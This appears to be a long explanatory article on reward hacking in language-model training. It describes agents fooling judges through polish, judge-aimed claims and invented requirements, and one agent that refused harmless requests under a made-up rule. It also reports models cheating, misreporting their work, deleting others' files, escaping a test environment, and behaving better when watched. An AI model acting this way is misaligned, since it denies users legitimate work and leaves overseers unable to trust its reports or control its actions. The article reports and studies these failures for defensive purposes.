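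| Critic | WritingBench | Key-point recall |
|---|---|---|
| None, untrained agent | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, frozen | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| Rewarded for better revisions only, then frozen | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| Rewarded for good critiques only, then frozen | 75.2 | 74.2 |
| Rewarded by TAISCORE, then frozen | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Rewarded by TAISCORE, adapting | 76.7 | 76.1 |

The small trained critic beat a frozen one 15 times its size, and adapting it helped further, though the fixed TAISCORE critic had already produced about four fifths of the total gain on both measures. The benefit of adapting was clearer when three human annotators compared writing from the agents trained with the fixed and adapting critics, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the adapting version on 36 prompts and the fixed one on 5, with 8 ties.

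Some of that preference may be unrelated to the critic. The adapting version also gave the agent fresh examples of its own improved writing each round, while the fixed version used drafts from the untrained agent throughout. The missing comparison is a frozen critic with three rounds of agent training.

Two other experiments show more directly that the content of the critique matters. Before the agent was trained, revising without a critique raised its WritingBench score by 1.0 point. Revising with a critique of a different draft raised it by 0.6, and revising with a critique of the actual draft raised it by 2.8.

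The researchers also trained critics for three agents and used each critic to train Qwen3-8B. The critic made for Qwen3-8B itself improved it by 3.6 points, the one made for Qwen3-4B by 2.8, and the one made for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 2.3. An agent after one round of training is probably more like its earlier version than Qwen3-8B is like a small Llama model, so a critic that is one round behind should still be worth using.

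## How the agent learns to satisfy the judge without meeting the standard

An agent and its critic can stay evenly matched for a whole training run without the agent's work improving, because the agent is rewarded for favourable verdicts and can get them in ways other than doing better work.

### Four ways to win without better work

Most exploits fall into four kinds, and a single biography can contain several of them.

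| What the agent does | Example in a biography | Why the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the work look better | A confident tone and very precise dates | These features went with good work in the judge's training data |
| Makes claims aimed at the judge | A note vouching for the text's accuracy | The judge treats the note as evidence |
| Avoids risky content | Silence about the disputed years of a career | Nothing is left to mark wrong |
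| Makes errors that the judge shares | A degree from a university that never existed | The judge also takes the university to be real |

A developer can test whether polish sways the judge by giving it a plain version and a polished version of the same facts. Counting the agent's claims reveals avoidance, as it did when agents became more precise by saying less. Errors shared by the agent and the judge are the hardest to find because both models treat them as correct. Critics can also write spurious critiques to sway the judge.

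In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what the agent takes advantage of: the surface of the work, the hidden reasoning behind it, the judge, or the environment in which the judging takes place. An agent that exploits the environment, for example by editing the test file in the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, doesn't have to persuade anyone. Training a better judge won't help if the agent can change what the judge sees, so the developer has to take away the agent's access to the tests and logs.

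The survey traces all these exploits to compression. A judge reduces everything that matters about a biography to one number, so very different biographies can get the same score. Suppose an agent writes 100 biographies, and 5 get top marks because the facts are right while 40 get top marks because they read well. Training reinforces all 45, so it mostly rewards smooth writing. The agent drifts towards whichever way of getting a high score it already finds easier.

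Wang and colleagues also expect exploits to escalate as agents become more capable, from exploiting surface features to tampering with the environment. That may be broadly right, but an agent can manipulate a judge without being especially capable. In the next experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to deceive much stronger ones.

### How an agent fooled the reference judge as well

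*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and Yale University, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are better for training. The researchers used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with a strong model in place of people. This reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9.

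They then trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples. Some gave a score straight away. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and then trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward

1 − (predicted score − reference score)²/81.

A judge received a reward of 0.99 if it was off by one point and 0.89 if it was off by three. This second stage mainly taught the judges to follow the required format.

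Finally, the researchers trained three agents, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the agents' answers to 1,000 new requests.

When the training judge didn't reason, its scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell steeply. A larger training judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but no judge size prevented the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

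With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. On a chart, this would look like a successful run in which the agent had suddenly learned something important.

One agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, stopped doing the tasks. It refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text aimed at the judge to make it look as if the answer had already ended and someone had approved it. The agent did this consistently across 100 examples, and the reference judge gave it high marks for refusing correctly.

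The researchers had seen signs of this behaviour in early runs, so the judge's instructions already warned against it. They tried rewording the instructions, changing the format and adding rules aimed at this trick, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

### Why a second judge approved

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different requests, a different judge and a different scoring method. In this benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The researchers also trained a second Llama agent against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, which took about six times as long. The table gives both agents' scores beside those of two leading models of 2025.

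| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama agent, trained on comparisons | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama agent, trained on scores | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

The agent trained on comparisons also learned to restate the request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and marked the other answer down for not meeting them.

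A judge's agreement with the reference judge before training was a poor predictor of how a run would turn out. In the next table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Did the agent end with high marks from the reference judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning not copied | 85.1 | No |
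| 8B, reasoning not copied | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Yes |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally well, but only the one that had copied the reference judge's reasoning produced an agent with high marks. Copying about 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse exploitation than copying about 200, and copying nearly 1,000 led to the best scores.

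Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's thinking to be effective. But the agents got their high marks by deception, so the result may have another explanation. A small judge that imitates a larger one's reasoning probably picks up its weaknesses too, so a trick that works on the copy also works on the original. The other judges had different weaknesses, so tricks that fooled them failed with the reference judge, which made the exploitation easy to see. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

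If a developer had used gpt-oss-120b as the hidden check in this experiment, the judge–truth gap would have looked small throughout. A stronger second judge can reveal a problem, but its approval doesn't prove that the work is good, especially when one judge learned from the other.

A person reading the answers would have noticed the problem at once. If one answer in ten uses a trick, someone who reads 20 answers has an 88 per cent chance of seeing it. If one in a hundred does, the chance is only 18 per cent, and a reader could miss a subtler trick even when it appears. In OpenAI's prover–verifier experiments, people working under time pressure became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as it trained.

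The study's most striking result depends partly on the starting model, because the agents based on Qwen models did much worse on the public benchmark. The study also used only fixed judges. Liu and colleagues suggest adversarial training, updated instructions and panels of judges as possible remedies, but they tried only new instructions for the reference judge, which didn't help. Panels alone may not be enough, because Zhou's self-play on school maths produced wrong answers that a strict panel of three judges also accepted.

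### Whether the agent follows the task or the grader

An agent can stumble on a trick and repeat it without having any model of the judge. It can also learn to work out what the judge rewards and produce that. The second habit is more worrying because it would carry over to new judges and tasks. It is also hard to detect, because whenever the judge rewards the right thing, an agent that pursues the judge's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal.

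*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to separate the two. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and measures it by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

They don't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. Instead, they fine-tune the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one version, the documents describe a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the preferences swapped. The conflict matters, because otherwise the model might infer that users want whatever the grader wants. The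 measure of reward-seeking is

logit R₁ − logit R₂, with logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)),

where R₁ is how often the model uses a given style when the documents say the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it uses that style when they say the users do. Zero means the model favours neither side, and a positive value means it sides with the grader. If the rates are 80 and 40 per cent, for instance, the result is about 1.8.

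The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training, which is plausible, but small differences in the method's results still deserve caution.

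They then tested four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its abilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. This makes it less likely that the later models had simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

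Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but completing the task required breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

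The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the first set had little effect on its behaviour. The fall to 9 per cent shows that the model could keep a promise, but whether it did depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

These models were unfinished, and people never used them in this form. The experiment also didn't compare a fixed grader with an adapting one. However, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift grew only from 2 to 15.

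Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of this behaviour. On tests designed to bring it out, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in about 30 per cent of their transcripts but took actions aimed at it in about 40 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so a monitor that looked only for such rationales would have missed the rest.

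### What carries over after training

An agent that learns to cheat a judge in training may also misbehave in other tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by giving a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate rewards and then training it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary bad actors, though the training had not rewarded either behavior.

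The timing suggests that the cheating caused the misalignment. The model's results on six misalignment tests got worse at about the point where it began to cheat successfully in more than 2 per cent of its attempts. They didn't get worse in a comparison run where the researchers used the same environments but penalised cheating. The hints alone hadn't made the model misaligned either.

Forbidding the cheat in the prompt can backfire. This may be because rewarding a shortcut that the instructions prohibit teaches the model to disregard instructions. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt instead permits the shortcut, so taking it is no longer disobedience. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects on later behaviour.

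The comparison run is encouraging for adversarial training, because a critic that catches cheating would supply the same kind of penalty. But Anthropic's researchers knew which shortcuts to penalise, whereas a critic has to find them, and the agent is still rewarded for every shortcut the critic misses.

Cheating can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among those who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Agents were then given a new problem with an empty record. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per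 cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had earlier seen an empty record.

After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

This matters for systems such as ECHO, which show the agent a critique before its next attempt. A critique that explains an exploit in detail might also teach the agent to use it. Vaid didn't study critics, so this is only a possibility, but it would be prudent to train the judge on caught exploits without showing them to the agent.

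### How often newer models cheat

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, by taking an action that was forbidden or outside the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When questioned afterwards, the models often didn't admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

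More recent figures vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

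| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from Faisal and the others from Gray Swan. The low rates show that current training doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating, but they don't show which training methods reduced it. The companies may have used adversarial judges, better tests, penalties for known exploits or something else.

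A low rate on one benchmark may not hold on another. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) gives Gray Swan's figure as 4.1 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 10 per cent for Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of situations designed to tempt models into cheating.

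The same post reports a quick test of whether a model behaves better when it knows that someone is watching. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The test covered a single task, and the author calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a hidden check has to be hidden from the agent as well as the judge, because an agent that recognises an audit may behave unusually well during it.

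In several attempts, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code, and the automatic grader correctly marked those attempts as cheating. They nearly misled the author too, because they seemed to be honest work until a closer reading.

### Whether an adapting judge removes the incentive

Proponents of adversarial training argue that a fixed judge loses because the agent can keep searching for its weaknesses while the judge never adapts. If the judge or critic also learns, it gets better at catching exploits as the agent gets better at finding them. Checking work is also often easier than producing it, which should favour the judge.

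Some of the experiments already described support this, including Google DeepMind's debates and the imitation of GPT-5-Chat, in which the student exploited a frozen discriminator but not one that kept adapting.

Wang and colleagues are less optimistic. They warn that an agent and judge that adapt together can develop the same blind spots, and that the agent can learn to see the judge as something separate from the task that it can manipulate. On this view, the agent learns more about how judges work from each repair and can apply that knowledge to other tasks.

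A more basic objection is that the judge can learn what the developer wants only from scarce sources outside the loop, such as labels, looked-up facts or human decisions. The agent, meanwhile, can make any number of attempts and learns something from every verdict. Competition makes better use of the outside information but doesn't add to it. When the agent finds a new and ambiguous shortcut, someone has to decide whether it counts as cheating. Making the judge stronger doesn't settle that question, and agents will find more of these cases as they get better at searching.

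Even so, a few human labels can be enough to catch an exploit, because successful exploits spread. Suppose a developer has people grade 100 random answers in each round and uses the grades to update the judge. An exploit found in one answer in a thousand has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. But if it earns extra reward, training makes it more common, and once a fifth of the answers use it, the sample will contain about 20 examples. The judge can then learn to reject it. A critic that searches for faults might find it sooner.

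This works only if the graders recognise the exploit. If they don't, those 20 answers become examples of good work, and the updated judge rewards the exploit more confidently than before. Updating the judge therefore removes the agent's incentive to use exploits that the anchor can expose, but strengthens its incentive to find the others.

Reward-seeking makes the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward, so training puts no pressure on it to change how it makes decisions. When the grader catches it, the agent may learn only what that grader checks. In earlier work, members of the same team found that training models not to scheme generalized less well when the models were more aware of their graders.

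Many serious failures don't involve ambiguous cases. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Almost any current model would have answered, if asked, that this was unacceptable, but that judgment had no effect on the reward. A critic that inspected the agents' actions as well as their results could help with failures like this, even if it could never settle the ambiguous ones.

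Researchers do not yet know how much exploitation remains once the obvious kinds are gone. To find out, people would have to search an agent's work for new exploits after long training against an adapting judge. Most experiments so far have relied on benchmarks or other AI judges instead.

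## Attacking and repairing the judge, and deciding when to stop

A developer can look for the judge's weaknesses before the agent finds them. A separate model, the *attacker*, searches for poor work that the judge scores highly, such as a biography full of invented prizes. Something other than the judge confirms that the work is poor. The developer then retrains the judge on the confirmed cases and runs the attacker again.

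The hardest part is confirming that the judge has made a mistake. An unusual biography may get a high score because the judge is wrong or because the biography is good, and retraining on good biographies labelled as bad would teach the judge to reject good work. People could check every case, but that is slow and expensive, so most methods use a substitute for human review.

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), an early version of the idea, used human authorship as a substitute for new preference labels. The reward model and the agent took turns updating, and the reward model learned to score human answers above the agent's. This made the reward model more accurate without any new labels. But if the agent's answer is better than the human one, this training teaches the reward model to prefer the worse answer.

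### Two judges that disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model in place of people. Their method, Adv-RM, comes from NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology. It trains the attacker by reinforcement learning with the reward

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the judge under attack and R₂ is the second model's score, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker earns this only if R₁ is higher than the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than a high score from the first. Here are three invented biographies with λ = 10.

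| Biography | R₁ | R₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and ordinary | 0.5 | 0.4 | −3.5 |
| Gibberish in the middle | 1.5 | −3.0 | 31.5 |
| Fluent, with an invented university | 2.0 | 2.0 | −18.0 |

The last row shows the method's main weakness. If both models give the invented university a high score, the formula steers the attacker away from it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss errors that all its reward models share.

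Disagreement between the two models is a good sign of poor work only when it is extreme. Using a larger reward model to measure quality, the researchers found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one among the attacker's answers (−0.70). They therefore kept only the attacker's answers on which the two models disagreed far more than on ordinary answers.

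The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed 100, 83 and 79 per cent of the sampled attacks. For the model that gave high scores to gibberish, Llama 405B confirmed only 24 per cent, so a developer who relied on that AI judge would have missed most of the faults the annotators found.

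To repair the judge, the researchers paired each answer the attack found with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new judge from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked and they stopped. Adding many more pairs made the resulting agent worse, perhaps because the answers the attack found were so similar that the judge overfitted to them.

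With real preference data, the agent kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as it did with an ordinary judge. In experiments where a reward model defined true quality, the agent's best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that it could train safely for longer. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

The judge's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed (83.3 before and 84.0 after). As with *Cooper*'s refreshed reward model, a fixed test would not have shown most of the benefit. Similarly, in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the most heavily attacked reward model did worse than the original on ordinary held-out data, yet agents trained against it did better.

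### Writers of known quality

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, rely on knowing what kind of model wrote an answer. Their method, REFORM, uses one model that has learned to write answers people prefer and another that has learned from the same data with the preferences reversed. As the second model writes, the method looks at its most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

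judge's score for the text so far + α × log(token's probability).

The constant α keeps the text fluent. The result should be a bad answer that the judge scores highly. The method also steers the good writer towards low scores, to find good answers that the judge underrates, because a judge repaired only on bad answers it overrated may become too strict.

The researchers attacked the 5 per cent of training pairs that the judge ranked most confidently, and kept the new answers that reversed its ranking. This added about 10 per cent to the training data. The repaired judge performed better on average with padding, repetition and misspellings, but slightly worse with capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs.

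Agents trained against the repaired judge were at least as harmless as before, according to Gemini. But the reinforcement-learning run used early stopping, so it doesn't show whether the repair would delay reward hacking in a long run.

REFORM assumes that a bad writer's answer stays bad as the search steers it towards a high score. This may not hold, because changing text to raise its score from a mostly accurate judge can also improve the text. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check answers when measuring the quality of the search, but they trained on the answers it found without labelling them again. They suggest that people could label these answers to make the repair more reliable.

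### A program that confirms wrong steps

In mathematics, a program can help confirm that the attacker has produced a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a judge that marks each step of a solution. The attacker rewrites a correct step to contain an error. A program then compares the numbers, symbols and units with the original to decide whether the new step is wrong.

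| Rewritten step | Judge's verdict | Attacker's reward | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | 1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The attacker gets no reward when the judge wrongly rejects a sound step, so training doesn't encourage it to produce false finds. The judge is trained on equal numbers of correct steps and attacks. Some of the attacks come from earlier versions of the attacker, so that the judge doesn't forget how to catch old errors.

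The errors became subtler over training. In a problem about rolling a die twice, the early attacker miscounted the odd faces. A later version correctly calculated the probability in each of two cases, but then took a plain average of the two, even though one case was twice as likely, and got 1/4 instead of 2/9.

The researchers also used the judge to train Gemma-3-12B by reinforcement learning. The agent scored 86.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 80.0 when the reward depended only on the final answer and 83.0 with the strongest rival step judge. In a separate test, the judge guided four models as they solved problems. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over the same rival, but a plain average of the scores it lists gives about 2.3.

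The judge still accepted some solutions that used theorems where they don't apply. For example, it passed one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate. The researchers suspect that the attacker had trouble inventing errors of this kind. The program may also treat a valid step as wrong if the step reaches a different expression from the worked solution.

### An auditor that withholds reward

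In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the judge, a reward model, unchanged and train a separate model, the Auditor, to detect when the judge is being exploited. The Auditor's training data includes answers people preferred, and it uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. They also train an attacker, the Hacker, to get high scores from the reward model, and give it a higher reward when the Auditor mistakes its exploits for genuine answers.

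Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so the researchers select suspicious ones by

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the answer people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer scores 3, the rejected one 1, and the Hacker's 7, G is 2. C is close to 1 if, inside the reward model, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. With G = 2, S is 0.2 when C = 0.9 and 1.8 when C = 0.1. A high S therefore means the answer earned a very high score in an unusual way.

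The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train the real agent with the reward

judge's score × A^γ,

where A is the Auditor's estimate and γ sets the severity. In one test, genuine answers had an average A of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, answers at those levels keep about 79 and 4 per cent of their reward. The formula needs scores that are never negative, because multiplying −2 by 0.04 would raise it.

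The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Length (tokens) | Cheating on code tests (%) | Code solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary judge | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Judge retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
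| Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining the judge on the Hacker's answers produced most of the improvement, and the Auditor added the rest. Beigi and colleagues argue that an agent can eventually get around a retrained judge, while the Auditor keeps checking every answer. But the Auditor is frozen too, so the agent might have learned to get around it in a longer run. The Auditor's advantage could instead come from its access to the judge's internal activity. Because the method needs that access, it won't work with a judge available only through an outside company's service.

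An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding fairly well, and vice versa, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when an Auditor was trained on either of these and tested on code cheating, or the reverse. A developer therefore can't assume that a repair for one kind of exploit will cover a very different kind.

### Who confirms the fault

| Method | What stands in for a human check | What can go wrong |
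|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Preference Optimization | A person wrote the better answer | The agent's answer may be better |
| Adv-RM | A second reward model gives a very low score | Both reward models may share the error |
| REFORM | A model trained to write bad answers wrote it | The search may have improved the answer |
| Step-level training | A program compares it with a worked solution | A valid alternative may count as wrong |
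| Adversarial Reward Auditing | The answer scored highly in an unusual way | An exploit may resemble good work inside the judge |

The program's check depends least on another model's opinion, but few tasks have the worked solutions it needs. For a task like writing a biography, a developer could let Adv-RM's attacker search widely and have people confirm a sample of what it finds.

Some newer systems rely on language models to both find and repair the judge's flaws. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model compares high- and low-scoring answers during training and lists flaws that the judge seems to reward. These flaws then become penalties. The model's instructions allow an empty list, so it doesn't have to invent a flaw. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) uses an adversary and a repair step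 to improve the reward. The result rose from 0.418 to 0.521 with one frozen 9-billion-parameter model in every supporting role, including scoring the validation answers. This shows that repair can take little compute, but every stage could miss a fault that the model can't recognise.

### Penalise or discard

After detecting an exploit, the developer can lower the answer's reward (a *penalty*) or leave the answer out of training (*screening*). A December 2025 benchmark compared the two by having Qwen3-4B solve programming problems with code that could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Nobody told the model this, but it learned to cheat in every unprotected run, usually within 80 to 100 updates. After 200 updates, it cheated on about 79 per cent of new problems.

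When the monitor always recognised cheating, penalties kept cheating near zero and screening kept it below 1 per cent. In both cases the agent solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. Cheating still took hold in one of three runs when the penalties came from a monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80 per cent of the time, yet its penalties prevented cheating. An AI judge was right about half the time but caught 85 to 95 per cent of the cheats. Its penalties gave some protection, though the agent learned less because many of the penalties were for honest work. When the researchers used the same judge for screening, cheating took hold in two of three runs.

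One failure came from the size of the penalty. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5 for its format, and a successful cheat earned 3.5. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that catches 90 per cent of cheats, cheating earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is still better than failing honestly. A penalty of 4 lowers the average to −0.1. In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the share of cheats caught, which is 3/0.9, or about 3.3 in this case. A larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor is wrong about honest work.

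Screening failed differently. When a monitor discarded more than half the answers, the few cheats it missed made up a large share of the remaining successful answers, and training quickly reinforced them.

The agent may also have learned to exploit the monitors. In runs where cheating became common, the monitor's accuracy had fallen by about 16 points by the end. In one of these runs, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the AI judge was least accurate on long answers. In another, the agent added more comments that misdescribed its code. There were too few runs to be sure that these changes caused the monitors to fail. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a rate of 40 to 60 per cent, so testing a safeguard in only one run could easily be misleading.

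### Judges that go out of date

A judge can lose accuracy even if no agent is trying to exploit it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers written by the same model. Some judges were trained on answers from older models, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of the maths problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42 to 50 per cent. None of these models had trained against the judges.

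Across three judge models and three training methods, judges trained on older answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on newer ones. Some of that drop may reflect subtler mistakes in the newer answers. It is fairer to compare both kinds of judge on the newer answers, where judges trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate. They remained fairly good at judging older answers, where changes in accuracy ranged from a 3.3-point loss to a 2.1-point gain.

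A developer may not need to train a new judge from scratch each time. When Singh and colleagues continued training old judges on newer answers, two of the three judge models came within a point of judges trained only on the newer answers. The third was 3.3 points behind.

Almost all the judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points. An audit that reuses the judge's training questions can therefore make the judge look much better than it is, even if the answers are new.

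### When to repair, roll back or stop

The experiments support a general procedure for acting on an audit, but they don't establish exact thresholds. The procedure depends mainly on two figures from the hidden check, the agent's accuracy and the judge–truth gap.

| Change in the hidden check | What to do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises and the gap is steady | Continue |
| Accuracy holds or rises, but the gap clearly widens | Pause the agent and repair the judge |
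| The judge rejects clearly more correct work | Pause and repair the judge with examples of good work |
| Accuracy clearly falls and the gap widens | Return to the last good version of the agent, repair the judge, then resume |
| Accuracy clearly falls but the gap is steady | Return to the last good version and look for a fault in the training |
| Accuracy has levelled off after a repair | Stop |

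Rolling back is safer than retraining a damaged agent, because Wolf and colleagues found that agents that had exploited an early judge were hard to correct. If the agent edits its tests or acts outside its permitted environment, the developer should stop at once, regardless of the other figures.

How large a fall must be to count as clear depends on the number of answers. With 300 answers in each audit and accuracy around 55 per cent, chance alone can easily move accuracy by up to 8 points from one audit to the next, and the gap by up to about 7. If a smaller fall looks worrying, both versions of the agent can answer the same new prompts, which removes differences in prompt difficulty.

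The developer should draw new prompts from the reserve for every audit and keep audit answers out of the repair data. Before resuming training, the developer should test the repaired judge on good work as well as new attacks. A failed attack gives only limited reassurance, because the judge may still have faults that the attacker couldn't find.

Audits must be frequent enough to catch a rapid decline. In the Adv-RM experiments with real data, the agent trained against an ordinary judge did best at about 80 steps. An audit every 50 steps would be a reasonable start for such a run, with an extra one whenever reward or answer length jumps. Automatic scoring can be more frequent. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, describes scoring answers to held-out prompts every five steps. But those scores come from a reward model, so they can't replace an independent check.

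Once training stops, people who took no part in it should compare the final agent's work with the starting agent's, without knowing which is which. They need enough time to check claims, and the prompts should look like ordinary use in case the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. The reviewers should also search the highest-scoring answers for exploits. Any tools used for checking should be ones that never supplied a reward, such as a different reference work or a new set of code tests. Even if 300 randomly chosen answers contain no exploit, the true rate could be as high as about 1 per cent.

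### An invented training log

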